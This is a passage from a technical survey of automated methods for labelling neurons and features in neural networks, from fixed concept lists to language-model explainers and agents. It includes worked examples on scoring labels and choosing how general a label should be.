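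A logical formula treats its parts as equals. The formula "snow OR white wall" doesn't reveal whether the unit fires three times as strongly on snow. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), Oikarinen and Weng made the label a weighted sum that predicts the activation itself:

activation(x) ≈ w₁c₁(x) + w₂c₂(x) + …

Linear Explanations predicts a neuron's activation on an image x as a weighted sum of concept scores. Each score c measures how strongly a concept is present in x, and each weight w is learned from the neuron's activations. Only a few weights are nonzero. If the weights are 3 for "snow" and 1 for "white wall", the predicted activation is about 3 for a picture full of snow and about 1 for a picture of a white wall. Researchers often train linear probes, which do the reverse and predict a concept from a network's neurons.

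Because the label is a formula for the activation, anyone can compare its predictions with the real activations on new images, including weak activations. The label is less readable than a single word such as "snow", and its terms still come from a fixed list of concepts.

### When a list helps and how it fails

A fixed list is well suited to comparing networks, because every network's units are matched against the same concepts. *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (2021) took its concepts from lung diseases that doctors had already marked on chest X-rays, and counted the units that matched one. Networks first trained on CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, had more of these units and a greater variety of them. Free-text labels would be harder to count, since two units with the same response might be labeled "fluid around the lung"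 and "pleural effusion."

A fixed list also makes a label easier to check. Mu and Andreas point out that their formulas refer directly to annotated data and have an explicit score, while a model that writes free-text explanations can make mistakes that are hard to trace. The same concern applies to some list-based methods. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) note in *CoSy* that CLIP-Dissect has a wider choice of concepts than INVERT, which can use only its dataset's labels, but relies on a second model that is itself hard to interpret.

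The main weakness is that the right concept may not be on the list. Network Dissection partly avoids this, because a unit whose concept is missing from Broden should score badly and may fall below the cut-off. But it can still assign a similar concept, and it gave the label "crosswalk" to an AlexNet unit that people described as "horizontal lines". Methods without a cut-off return their best match even when it is poor.

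A longer list helps only up to a point. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) ran CLIP-Dissect with its 20,000-word list on several vision transformers and a ResNet-50, and discarded every unit that scored below its layer's average. That left about 310 to 330 of the 768 units in each transformer layer. Only 1,450 of the words appeared as labels across all the models, including "itinerary", "firefox" and "slashdot".

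Bykov and colleagues show that a label can mislead when the right concept is missing from the list. On the standard ImageNet photographs, INVERT labelled one unit of an image classifier "African chameleon", and the label passed the significance test. Earlier work had found that networks trained on ImageNet respond to Chinese watermarks, so Bykov and colleagues added 50 photographs with Chinese text laid over them and 50 with Latin text. The label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. This unit has one of the three largest weights into the classifier's "carton" class, so Chinese watermarks make the network more likely to classify a picture as a carton. The "African chameleon" label would have hidden this flaw, and INVERT found the right label only because somebody already suspected it and added it to the list.

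## Writing a free-text label with a language model

A method that chooses labels from a fixed list can't return "text on a screen" unless the list includes that phrase. A language model avoids this limit by writing the label itself. However, it will write a fluent description of almost any handful of examples, including ones with nothing in common, so much of the work on these methods goes into distinguishing good descriptions from merely plausible ones.

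### MILAN and the preference for specific wording

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann et al., 2022) introduced MILAN, which writes labels for units in vision networks. MILAN takes the 15 images that activate a unit most strongly and keeps only the regions where the activation is above the unit's 99th percentile. A captioning model then receives all the regions together and describes what they share.

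A captioning model on its own picks the description d with the highest p(d | E), the probability that a person would write d after seeing the regions E. People often write something correct but generic. For one AlexNet unit they wrote "text", when the unit responds specifically to text on screens. MILAN corrects for this with pointwise mutual information, which compares how likely a description is for this unit with how likely it is for any unit:

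pmi(d; E) = log p(d | E) − log p(d)

Suppose the captioning model gives "text" a probability of 0.10 and "text on screens" 0.08 for these regions, while across all units the two phrases have probabilities of 0.05 and 0.001. Captioning alone would choose "text", but the score favors "text on screens". That phrase is 80 times as likely as usual, for a score of log 80, or about 4.4, while "text" is only twice as likely, for a score of log 2, or about 0.7. CLIP-Dissect's penalty for words that fit almost anything has the same form.

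The subtraction also penalizes ordinary words such as "the", which makes the descriptions clumsy. Hernandez and colleagues therefore multiply log p(d) by 0.2 and apply the formula only to a shortlist of 50 descriptions that the captioning model rates highly. This weight gives specific descriptions only a modest bonus. "Text on screens" is 50 times rarer than "text", yet it would score lower if the captioning model assigned it less than about half the probability of "text".

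MILAN's main drawback is the human labour it requires. Both probabilities come from models trained on descriptions that people wrote for 20,000 units in seven networks, with three people describing each unit. Hernandez and colleagues tested MILAN by holding a network out of training and comparing MILAN's labels for it with the human ones. For an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, MILAN's labels scored 0.38 on BERTScore, which measures how close two texts are in meaning, while plain captioning scored 0.34 and Network Dissection 0.24. For a ResNet trained to recognise scenes, MILAN scored only slightly higher than plain captioning, 0.31 against 0.30.

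MILAN does worst on images unlike those in its training data. It described one unit's images of brass instruments as noodle dishes. It labeled another unit "similar color patterns", which is hard to refute and gives almost no information. Sometimes it described the surroundings instead of the region where the unit fired.

The labels are still good enough to search by. Hernandez and colleagues took image classifiers trained on photographs with blurred faces and checked by eye every unit whose label mentioned a face or part of one. They found 142 face units, compared with 213 in the same networks trained on ordinary photographs, so blurring had reduced face detection but not eliminated it. In another experiment, they trained a classifier on images that often had the class name printed in the corner, then tested it on images with random class names. Deleting 13 units whose labels mentioned text,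 words or letters raised accuracy from 58.8% to 63.7%.

### Explain, simulate, score

In May 2023 Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), a team at the AI company OpenAI, published *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They replaced the specially trained captioner with GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest general-purpose model, and had it label every neuron in the much smaller GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, or 307,200 in all. The method has three steps:

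1. **Explain.** Run 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and find the five that contain the neuron's highest activations. Give GPT-4 these excerpts as a list of tokens, each with its activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and have it write a short label.
2. **Simulate.** Give GPT-4 the label and some new text, without the activations, and have it predict the neuron's activation on each token. The prediction is an average of the numbers from 0 to 10, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each.
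3. **Score.** Compute the correlation between the simulated activations and the real ones.

The result of the last step is the simulation score. Take a neuron that fires on the names of dog breeds, and two candidate labels:

| Token | Real activation | Simulated from "dog breeds" | Simulated from "animals" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| beagle | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| leash | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |
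| spaniel | 10 | 8 | 8 |

The real activations average 4, and those simulated from "dog breeds" average 3.6. Multiplying the real value minus 4 by the simulated value minus 3.6 for each token, then adding the products, gives 88. The squared differences from the average add up to 88 for the real activations and 99.2 for the simulated ones, so the score is 88/√(88 × 99.2), or 0.94. For "animals" the same calculation gives 56/√(88 × 92.8), or 0.62, and the whole drop comes from one wrong guess, on "cat".

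Rescaling the simulated values doesn't change the correlation, so halving them all would leave the score at 0.94. The score depends on which tokens are in the test text. Without "cat" in the table, the two labels would score the same.

Neurons fire rarely, so random text may not activate a given neuron. Bills and colleagues therefore also computed scores on a mixture of the neuron's strongest excerpts and random ones. They used a more direct test too, called ablation scoring, which replaces the neuron's activations inside the network with the simulated ones. It measures how much the network's predictions change, relative to the change from replacing the activations with the neuron's average. A score of 1 means the predictions don't change, and 0 means the label does no better than the average. Ablation scoring took a lot of compute, and according to Atkinson and Feucht, the team mostly used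 correlation because it tracked ablation scoring reasonably well. The team also checked that people preferred higher-scoring labels, in case the simulator was picking up cues in the wording that people wouldn't notice.

Most labels scored poorly, with an average of 0.151. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 labels, or about one neuron in 300, scored at least 0.8, and that most of these neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4's labels were also worse than those written by people. Scores were lower for larger subject models (the models whose neurons are being labelled), possibly because later layers are harder to explain.

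A low score can mean that the label is bad or that no short label fits the neuron. In one experiment, the team had GPT-4 propose possible counterexamples to its own label, recorded the neuron's activations on them, and had GPT-4 revise the label to fit. This raised scores, as did using larger explainers, so the labels were partly responsible for the low scores. In another experiment, instead of labelling individual neurons, the team searched layer 10 for directions that are easy to label, alternately writing a label for a direction and adjusting the direction to match the simulated activations. These directions averaged 0.718, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons, which suggests that neurons are often awkward units to label. But the search optimizes the score itself, so it can find directions that are easy to describe and that the network makes little use of.

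### Labels that are too broad

Bills and colleagues credit Leo Gao with first noticing that their explanations were overly broad. The scoring method helps explain why these explanations were not rejected. The research group EleutherAI argues that simulation scoring is biased toward recall and that random counterexamples are a weak test of precision. A neuron that fires on "bank" only in passages about rivers could therefore score highly under the label "the word bank".

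*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the GPT-2 XL labels more strictly by checking whether a neuron fires on all the strings its label picks out and on no others. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates. Changing the activations of these neurons also had little or no effect on how the network handled the concepts in their labels.

Part of the reason is that the labels describe only what activates a neuron. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might help later layers predict a capital letter, or it might help count sentences, but the label would be "full stops" either way.

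### How the examples are presented, and what labels cost

GPT-4 received each excerpt as a column of tokens and numbers, which is hard to read and about four times as long as the text. In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) tried simpler layouts. The best one showed the plain excerpt followed by a list of the tokens on which the neuron fired strongly, and used 959 tokens per neuron instead of 2,338.

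When the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote the labels, this layout raised the average simulation score on randomly chosen neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. Five of the researchers, who didn't know which layout had produced which label, gave this layout's labels an average rating of 4.3 out of 5, compared with 3.5 for the other layout's. When GPT-4 wrote the labels, the layouts did about equally well on both measures, evidently because the stronger model could interpret either one, and the simpler layout was cheaper.

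The team's cost estimates are totals for the five layouts they compared. Dividing those totals by five gives a cost of about $0.50 to write labels for 1,000 neurons with GPT-3.5, and about $40 with GPT-4. Simulating and scoring 1,000 labels with a version of GPT-3.5 cost about $16, about 30 times as much as writing them with a comparable model. This made it expensive to write many labels for each neuron and keep the best.

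### Sampling many labels and keeping the best

*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reduced the compute needed for simulation by training a small model to do it. The paper labelled all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta. These neurons can have positive or negative activations, so each neuron gets a separate label for each sign, or pole. For example, one neuron activates positively on phrases such as "east coast" and "eastern Sierra", and negatively on places in the Pacific Northwest.

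The explainer sees 10 to 20 of the strongest excerpts, with markers around the tokens on which the neuron fires most, and writes 25 candidate labels. The researchers vary the excerpts from one attempt to the next so that the candidates differ. The simulator then scores each candidate on 20 strong excerpts and 5 random ones that the explainer hasn't seen. The candidates for one neuron in the model's last layer included these:

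| Candidate label | Score |
|---|---|
| word fragments "ab", "stab", "LAB", "CAB", "aty", "НАБ", "EB" | 0.86 |
| specific capitalized letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| mentions of stability, reliability, or questions about quality | 0.08 |
| specific delimited terms, particularly technical words | 0.04 |
| terms related to technical information or official documentation | 0.01 |

Someone who saw only the "stability" label might well believe it, because "stable" contains the fragment. "Delimited" in the fourth label probably refers to the markers in the explainer's prompt, which are unrelated to the text that activated the neuron. A method that accepted the first answer could have returned any of the five labels.

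Choi and colleagues also trained their explainer, a small OpenAI model called GPT-4o-mini. It wrote 50 candidate labels for each pole of 2,000 neurons, and they trained it on the best of each set so that it would write labels like those. They estimate that the untrained version would need 150 attempts to do as well as the trained one does in 50. Making the explainer reason step by step before answering lowered its scores, and they suspect this is because the candidates became less varied.

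On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the automatic labels scored 0.61 and a human expert's labels scored 0.55. The expert, one of the researchers, could check drafts against the simulator and revise them, but tried only about three per neuron and spent 3.6 minutes on each neuron. Because the simulator had been trained on machine-written labels and might have been biased towards them, Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison with an ordinary Llama 3.1 70B as the simulator. The scores fell to 0.38 for the automatic labels and 0.34 for the expert's. These results suggest that the machine, with 25 attempts, does roughly as well as a person with three.

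These scores aren't directly comparable to the 0.151 from 2023, because the subject model, the text and the simulator all changed. Even the layout of tokens and numbers that Bills and colleagues used scored above 0.151 in the new setup.

Writing the candidates cost $15,951 and simulation, previously the more expensive part, cost $5,174, for a total of about 4.6 cents per neuron.

Picking the highest-scoring of 25 labels helps only as far as the score is accurate. The test excerpts are mostly those that activate the neuron most strongly, and Choi and colleagues found "bible" neurons that were also active on text unrelated to the Bible. They conclude that they need a score for precision. They also warn that a trained simulator can learn links between wording and activations that a human reader wouldn't make, and would then give higher scores to labels that people find less clear.

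### Agents that run their own experiments

All of these methods label a unit largely from existing inputs, but an agent can make new ones. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann et al., 2024) describes MAIA, an agent that uses a version of GPT-4 that can process images. MAIA writes short programs that call a set of tools, looks at the results and decides what to try next.

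MAIA usually begins by retrieving the 15 ImageNet photographs that activate the unit most. If these mostly show bow ties, it can generate a picture of a pet in a bow tie and another of a child in one, and compare the activations. It can also edit a picture, such as by replacing the bow tie with a plain shirt, and check whether the activation falls. The edited picture serves as a contrastive example, so the agent doesn't have to find one in a probe set. Removing either the photographs or the image generator made MAIA's labels worse.

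To score the labels, Rott Shaham and colleagues had GPT-4 write prompts for images that should activate a unit and for images that shouldn't affect it, then measured the activations on both. They tested 100 units in each of three vision networks. In the last stage of a ResNet-152, the images matched to MAIA's labels produced an average activation of 7.10, against 5.41 for MILAN's. In the first layer the figures were 7.28 and 7.23, and in the next stage MILAN's was slightly higher. Experiments seem to help mainly in later layers, where units respond to more complicated things. Labels from human researchers with the same tools reached 7.89 in the last stage, although the researchers labelled only a quarter of the units.

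The team also built 85 artificial neurons with known labels, using an image-segmentation system to make each one respond to concepts they had typed in. Some responded to one concept, some to either of two, and some to one concept only when another was present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges chose which of two candidate labels was closer to the correct one. They preferred MAIA's label to MILAN's 73% of the time, and to the human researchers' label 53% of the time. The concepts had to be simple enough for the segmentation system to detect, so the test leaves out much of what real units respond to.

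Like human researchers, MAIA sometimes looks for evidence that fits its current guess and draws conclusions from too few images. To limit this, it can have a fresh copy of the model, which hasn't seen the guess, describe the images. The image tools also cause errors. When instructed to remove a bow tie, the editor sometimes left it in place, and a high activation would then look like evidence against a correct label. The researchers told MAIA to phrase its edits as replacements, which reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. They concluded that the agent still needs human supervision.

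Labeling each unit also takes a series of calls to a large model, and Rott Shaham and colleagues describe the price and rate limits of the better commercial tools as prohibitive. Later agents keep MAIA's design but change some of its components. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) uses a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and lets it reuse results from earlier experiments in its code. *AnyBottle* (2026) runs a shortened version of MAIA's instructions on smaller local models and makes the agent conclude after 25 rounds.

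### LINE and the labels missing from the list

Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) replaced the open-ended agent with a fixed loop in *LINE*. It needs only a small language model (Llama 3.1 8B), an image generator and the unit's activations. It works as follows:

1. Start a scoreboard with ten of ImageNet's 1,000 class names, five that activate the unit most and five chosen at random.
2. Have the language model read the scoreboard and propose a new concept. If "strawberry" and "cherry" both score well, it might propose "red fruit".
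3. Generate five images of the concept and run them through the network.
4. Add the concept to the scoreboard with its score, which is the unit's average activation on the five images.
5. After ten rounds, have the language model propose one more concept that sums up the top three, score that too, and return the highest-scoring concept of all.

For one neuron, the scoreboard began with labels such as "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the loop produced "weightlifting", which scored higher than any of the starting labels.

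The language model supplied the winning label for 25% of neurons on average across the networks tested, and for 44% in one case. For those neurons, a method limited to the starting list would have missed a better-scoring label. However, the starting list was ImageNet's class names, which are mostly animals and objects, and some of the networks had been trained to recognise scenes. A longer list, such as CLIP-Dissect's 20,000 words, would presumably have missed fewer. Scores based on five generated images are also noisy, so some of the new concepts may have won by luck.

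On images generated from each method's labels, LINE had an average AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.82 for INVERT. LINE had an advantage because it had chosen its labels using the same image generator as this test. When Zaigrajew and colleagues switched LINE to a different generator, its score dropped but was still higher than the others.

Another test used real photographs and correlated a unit's activations with how well each photograph matched the label, as scored by a separate model. LINE came first overall, but its average correlation was only about 0.047, against 0.041 for the runner-up, Describe-and-Dissect, which captions crops of a unit's top images. Describe-and-Dissect did better on the two networks trained on scenes. Images generated from a label can strongly activate a unit even when the label predicts very little about the unit's activations on ordinary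 photographs.

LINE is far simpler than MAIA, but it generates at least 55 images per neuron, and the image generator takes 88% of the computing time. It can't find a concept that the generator can't draw, which rules out abstract ideas and makes medical or satellite images difficult. It can also fail when the starting class names are unrelated to the neuron's concept, as with a neuron that responds to graduation clothing, whose concept it never found. With a polysemantic neuron, it may keep refining one meaning and miss the others.

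LINE scores labels by average activation, which also tends to favor narrower ones. For the weightlifting neuron, LINE proposed "table-based exercise" in its final step but didn't return it because it scored lower than "weightlifting". Zaigrajew and colleagues thought the rejected label captured the neuron's broader meaning well. Pictures of a broad concept will usually include some that the unit responds to only moderately, and these bring the average down. Simulation scoring on a neuron's strongest excerpts, by contrast, tends to let through labels that are too broad.

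## Choosing how general or specific the label should be

Several labels can be true of the same unit. A unit that fires on photographs of beagles, for example, also fires on photographs of dogs and of animals. These labels lead to different predictions about untested images, so it matters which one a method returns. Usually nobody chooses how general the label should be, and the result is a side effect of the scoring rule or of which examples the labeller sees.

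### Hierarchies of kinds

The taxonomic level of a label is how general it is within a hierarchy of kinds, such as beagle, hound, dog, animal. Researchers often take the hierarchy from WordNet, a dictionary of English designed for computer programs. Each entry is a meaning, represented by a set of synonyms, as Miller explains in *WordNet* (1995). Links connect each meaning to more general ones, called hypernyms, and to more specific ones, called hyponyms. For example, "tree" is a hypernym of "maple", and "sugar maple" is a hyponym of "maple". Most noun meanings have only one immediate hypernym, so the upward links usually form a single chain, such as sugar maple, maple, tree, plant.

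A word can have several places in WordNet's hierarchy. "Leaf" can mean part of a plant, a sheet of paper or a hinged section of a table, so the parent of the label "leaf" depends on which meaning applies. WordNet also separates parts from kinds. A brim is part of a hat but not a kind of hat, so "brim" is not a more specific version of "hat".

A single unit can match concepts at more than one level of detail. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) describes a neuron in a network for bird photographs that matched certain species and colours when the candidate concepts described whole birds, and certain body parts when they described parts. Searching all the concepts together gave the highest score, but the formulas have a maximum length, so separate searches can reveal concepts that the combined label leaves out.

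ImageNet's 1,000 classes are linked to WordNet, and Bykov and colleagues followed the links upwards to find 473 hypernyms, or more general terms. Every photograph in the "beagle" class therefore also counts as a dog and an animal, without anyone having to label it again.

### One unit, four true labels

Suppose a probe set of 10,000 images contains 4,000 animals. Of these, 1,000 are dogs, including 300 hounds, and 50 of the hounds are beagles. A unit fires on 240 images: 45 beagles, 165 other hounds, 20 other dogs and 10 other animals.

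| Label | Images that fit | Fitting images on which the unit fires | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| beagle | 50 | 45 | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| hound | 300 | 210 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| dog | 1,000 | 230 | 0.96 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| animal | 4,000 | 240 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

"Beagle" has the highest recall, "animal" the highest precision and "hound" the highest IoU. A method that used only one of these scores would return a single label, and the reader could not tell that another score would have produced a different one.

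Precision can't fall as a label becomes more general, because every image that fits a label also fits any more general one. A search that maximizes precision will therefore tend to choose the most general label in the hierarchy. Recall is highest here for the narrowest label, "beagle", because the unit fires on 90% of the beagles but only 66% of the other hounds and 3% of the other dogs. AUC, the score that INVERT uses, is also highest for "beagle". It is 0.94 for "beagle" and 0.85 for "hound" if the unit fires equally strongly on all 240 images and ties count as half.

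IoU follows a simple rule. Going from "beagle" to "hound" adds 250 images, and the unit fires on 165 of them and is silent on 85. The 165 were already in the union as false positives, so they add to the top of the fraction but not to the bottom. The 85 silent images add only to the bottom:

(45 + 165) / (245 + 85) = 210 / 330 = 0.64

Moving to a more general label raises the IoU whenever the ratio of firing to silent images among the images it adds is higher than the current IoU. Here the ratio is 165/85, or 1.9, and the current IoU is 0.18, so the IoU rises to 0.64. The next step, to "dog", adds 20 firing images and 680 silent ones. That ratio is 0.03, which is below 0.64, so the IoU drops.

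Even with IoU, the label with the highest score can depend on the mix of images in the probe set. Suppose the unit fires on only 75 of the other hounds, with everything else unchanged. The IoU is then 0.36 for "hound" and 0.29 for "beagle". If we add beagle photographs until there are 500, and the unit still fires on 90% of them, the IoU becomes 0.67 for "hound" and 0.74 for "beagle", so "beagle" becomes the best label without any change in the unit.

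All of these scores use the whole probe set, but many labellers see only the strongest examples. If this unit's ten strongest images are all beagles, such a labeller will label it "beagle", because nothing in those images suggests the 165 other hounds. Some real neurons become more general as their activations get weaker. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) describes a language-model neuron for the Titanic that also activates weakly on stories about other voyages and about steam engines. "The Titanic" and "sea voyages of that era" would each be a reasonable label for part of its activation range.

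General labels also fail to tell units apart. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) grouped the neurons of an image classifier under parent categories. "Dog" alone accounted for more than 146 of 2,048 neurons, probably in part because ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds. The grouping helps summarize the network, but narrower labels are needed to show how those neurons differ.

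### The level people prefer

People have a preferred level of generality, which can influence the labels they write. *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch, Mervis and colleagues, 1976) calls it the basic level, the most general level at which the members of a category still have many attributes in common. "Chair" is at the basic level, "furniture" is above it and "kitchen chair" is below it.

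The team asked students to list attributes of things at each level and kept those that at least six of 20 students mentioned. This left three attributes for furniture, an average of nine for tables, lamps and chairs, and an average of 10.3 for narrower kinds such as kitchen tables. The label "chair" therefore gives much more information than "furniture", but only a little less than "kitchen chair".

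In another experiment, students wrote names under pictures of 54 objects, and 1,595 of their 1,618 answers were at the basic level. Some students saw two kinds of each object, such as a kitchen chair and a living-room chair, so the basic name "chair" did not distinguish them. They still gave the basic name in 530 of 540 answers. Other students recognised nearly all the more specific names when tested, so not knowing those names doesn't explain the result.

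For living things, the students treated "tree", "fish" and "bird" as basic, one level more general than the "maple", "trout" and "eagle" the researchers had predicted. Knowledge can also change the preferred level. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) found that in their own field, experts used the more specific names as often as the basic ones.

A person who labels a unit "bird" may therefore be following a naming habit, since most people would write the same word whether the unit fires on all birds or only on sparrows. MILAN's captioner, which learned from human descriptions, had a similar tendency. General-purpose language models also learned from human writing, so they probably have some of this habit too.

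Rosch and colleagues faced the same problem that precision has in the beagle example. They wanted to measure how well attributes such as feathers predict a category, but they noted that an ordinary probability would always be highest for the most general category, because anything that is a bird is also an animal. They instead scored each category by adding up how well each of its attributes predicts it. General categories score low because their members have few attributes in common, and very specific ones do too because they share most of their attributes with their neighbours.

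### Raising the minimum size

The simplest way to control the level is to rule out concepts that are too small. INVERT's minimum concept size does this, as Bykov and colleagues show for one neuron of a small image classifier:

| Label | Share of images covered | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck | 0.3% | 0.96 |
| recreational vehicle OR truck, but not pickup | 0.7% | 0.92 |
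| public transport OR motor vehicle, but not car | 1.6% | 0.82 |

All three rows describe large vehicles. The first joins siblings with OR, which often means that the unit responds to something near their common parent. But the setting doesn't determine which row to prefer. The first row has the highest AUC, and the researcher picks the minimum size.

### HINT

Wang, Lee and Qi (2022), in *HINT*, start from a concept at any level and look for the neurons that help a network recognise it. Their concepts are ImageNet's classes and the WordNet categories above them. For a concept such as "mammal", the method works as follows:

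1. Run photographs of mammals through the network and estimate, from gradients, how much each position in a layer's activation grid affects the network's output for the concept. Put the estimates on a scale from 0 to 1. Keep the positions that reach 0.5 as examples of "mammal" and treat the rest as background.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the activations at the mammal positions from those for other concepts and for the background.
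3. Give each neuron a contribution score, based on the Shapley value. This is a measure from game theory of how much one player adds to a team, averaged over many possible teams. Here it measures how much the classifier's output changes when the neuron joins a random group of other neurons.

The networks in the study had learned only the specific classes, but general categories were easy to find in their later layers. In one network, VGG-19, the classifier for "mammal" had an F1 score of 0.04 in an early layer and about 0.8 in a late one. F1 is an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low. Neuron 445 in the late layer contributed more than any other neuron to the classifiers for "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", and it also contributed to the one for "canine".

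Wang and colleagues tested the associations by building classifiers from the top-scoring neurons and using them to locate objects in photographs. They counted a predicted box as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box was above 0.5. On ImageNet, a classifier for "whole", a WordNet category that includes animals, people and plants, was correct on 64.7% of images using 10% of the neurons in a layer of another network, VGG-16. The best method designed for the task was correct on 52.0%. On a set of bird photographs, the classifier for "animal" scored 66.6%, compared with 69.3% for the best such method.

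This is good evidence that the chosen neurons together encode the concept, but it doesn't establish a label for any single neuron. A neuron that fires only on carnivores helps separate animals from cars, so it would score well for "animal" without being an animal detector. The formula also uses the absolute size of the change, so a neuron whose activity is evidence against a concept can rank high for it. Neuron 445's five scores show that it is useful at five levels, but not which level describes it best.

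The method can also reveal associations that don't follow from any hierarchy. Neuron 199 contributed to both "bird" and "car", and the bird classifier responded to car wheels. Wang and colleagues say the method can't handle concepts outside the hierarchy or below its lowest level, so it could find "beagle" but not "beagle puppy".

### Concept Induction

A much larger hierarchy allows more specific labels. In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) used a hierarchy of about two million classes taken from Wikipedia. They trained a network to recognise ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and streets, and labelled the 64 neurons in one of its last layers.

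For each neuron they collected the images on which its activation reached at least 80% of its maximum, the set P, and those on which it stayed at or below 20%, the set N. Each image came with a list of the objects in it, and the researchers linked every object to the Wikipedia class of the same name. An image that contains a door therefore also contains everything that the hierarchy places above "door". A program then searched for a class, or a combination of classes, that fits the images in P and not those in N. It ranked candidates by coverage:

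coverage = (images in P that fit + images in N that don't fit) / (all images in P and N)

Coverage is misleading when N is much larger than P. If the beagle unit's 240 images are P and the other 9,760 are N, a label that fits no image has a coverage of 0.976, close to the 0.980 of "beagle" and the 0.988 of "hound". Every neuron that Dalal and colleagues could label had a coverage above 0.96, so the score did little to separate good labels from bad ones. The label "plank and casserole" had a coverage of 0.998, but its neuron fired on less than 4% of new images found by searching for those words.

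The researchers expected some failures and treated each label as a hypothesis. They searched Google Images for the label, ran the results through the network, and counted the label as confirmed if the neuron fired on at least 80% of these images. Neuron 1, labeled "crosswalk", fired on 165 of 186 new crosswalk images (89%), but also on 29% of the images they had found for other neurons' labels. Twenty of the 64 neurons had a confirmed label.

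It isn't entirely clear what counted as firing. The paper defines it as reaching 80% of the neuron's maximum, which for neuron 1 is 8.72. But it also reports that 43 of 47 crosswalk images met this standard and that their average activation was 4.17, and under that definition both can't be true. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, a follow-up by Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), gives the same percentages for other neurons as the share of images on which the neuron fires at all. The original paper almost certainly used this weaker standard.

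A second test used the remaining images to check whether activations were higher for the label's images than for the others. Of the 20 labels, 19 passed. The exception was "building", whose neuron fired on 89% of the building images in the first test and on 72% of the rest. Some of the activations on the other images may have been correct, because those images came from searches for the other neurons' labels, including "skyscraper", which is a kind of building.

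The follow-up also shows that activation strength matters. The "building" neuron rose above 60% of its maximum on only 2.3% of the comparison images. Groups of neurons were more selective than single ones. Three neurons associated with "skyscraper" each fired on 52% to 70% of the other images, but all three fired together on 95% of skyscraper images and only 29% of the other images.

This test can't reveal that a label is at the wrong level of generality. Neuron 1 also fired on some images that the researchers had found by searching for "central reservation", "road and car" and "fire hydrant", so other road elements may have triggered it. If the neuron responds to street scenes in general, as it may, "crosswalk" is too narrow. The label would still pass the test, because a street detector fires on crosswalks too.

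The team later compared Concept Induction with CLIP-Dissect and with GPT-4, which was given lists of the objects in each set of images. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024) concludes that Concept Induction did best, but this depends on whether one counts neurons or different labels. GPT-4's labels passed both tests for 25 neurons, Concept Induction's for 19 and CLIP-Dissect's for 8. Concept Induction produced 19 different confirmed labels, GPT-4 produced 14 and CLIP-Dissect 5. GPT-4 gave many neurons the same label, and its instructions encouraged this by asking for classes of objects or a "general scenario".

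Concept Induction also worked on other sets of scenes. *Evaluation of Concept Induction in Explainable AI Using Multiple Datasets* (Akkamahadevi, Dalal and Hitzler, 2025) repeated the procedure on the original ten scenes and got 15 confirmed labels. Four other sets gave 17, 15, 19 and 7, and the 7 came from a network that had to recognise 50 kinds of scene. One neuron, labelled "counter and bulletin board", fired on 97.5% of the images matching its label and 96.9% of the others, so it met the 80% standard but failed the second test.

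### When the unit itself changes level

How specific a feature is also depends on how many features the autoencoder has. Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders of several sizes on the same layer and found that a feature in a small one often corresponds to several narrower features in a larger one, which they called feature splitting. In the autoencoder with 512 features, one feature fired on base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. In the one with 4,096 features, three did: one mostly on the letters, one mostly on the digits and one on base64 that encodes ordinary text. The label "base64" fits the single feature in the smaller autoencoder but is too broad for any of the three in the larger one.

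Splitting can also make a general feature miss some of the cases it seems to cover. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) examines features that seemed to detect the first letter of a word. One fired on words starting with S but not on "short". A separate feature for "short" fired instead, and its direction also carried the information that the word starts with S. The paper calls this *feature absorption*.

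A dog feature can fail to activate on beagles because of the penalty that keeps most features inactive. Suppose "dog" and "beagle" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and a photograph of a beagle has a strength of 1 along each. Two separate features reconstruct it perfectly with activations of 1 each, for a total penalty of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions also reconstructs it perfectly, with an activation and penalty of √2, or about 1.41. The autoencoder therefore gets a lower penalty if the beagle feature points halfway and the dog feature is inactive on beagles.

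The hole barely affects an overall score. On the probe set from the table, a dog feature that fires on every dog except beagles has 100% precision and 95% recall, but its recall on beagles is zero. An auditor who relied on this feature to find every dog would miss every beagle. A more accurate label would be "dogs other than beagles".

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training to discourage this. They put the features in order and require the first few to rebuild the activations without the rest, then a longer list, and so on up to the full set. The training error is the sum over these lengths:

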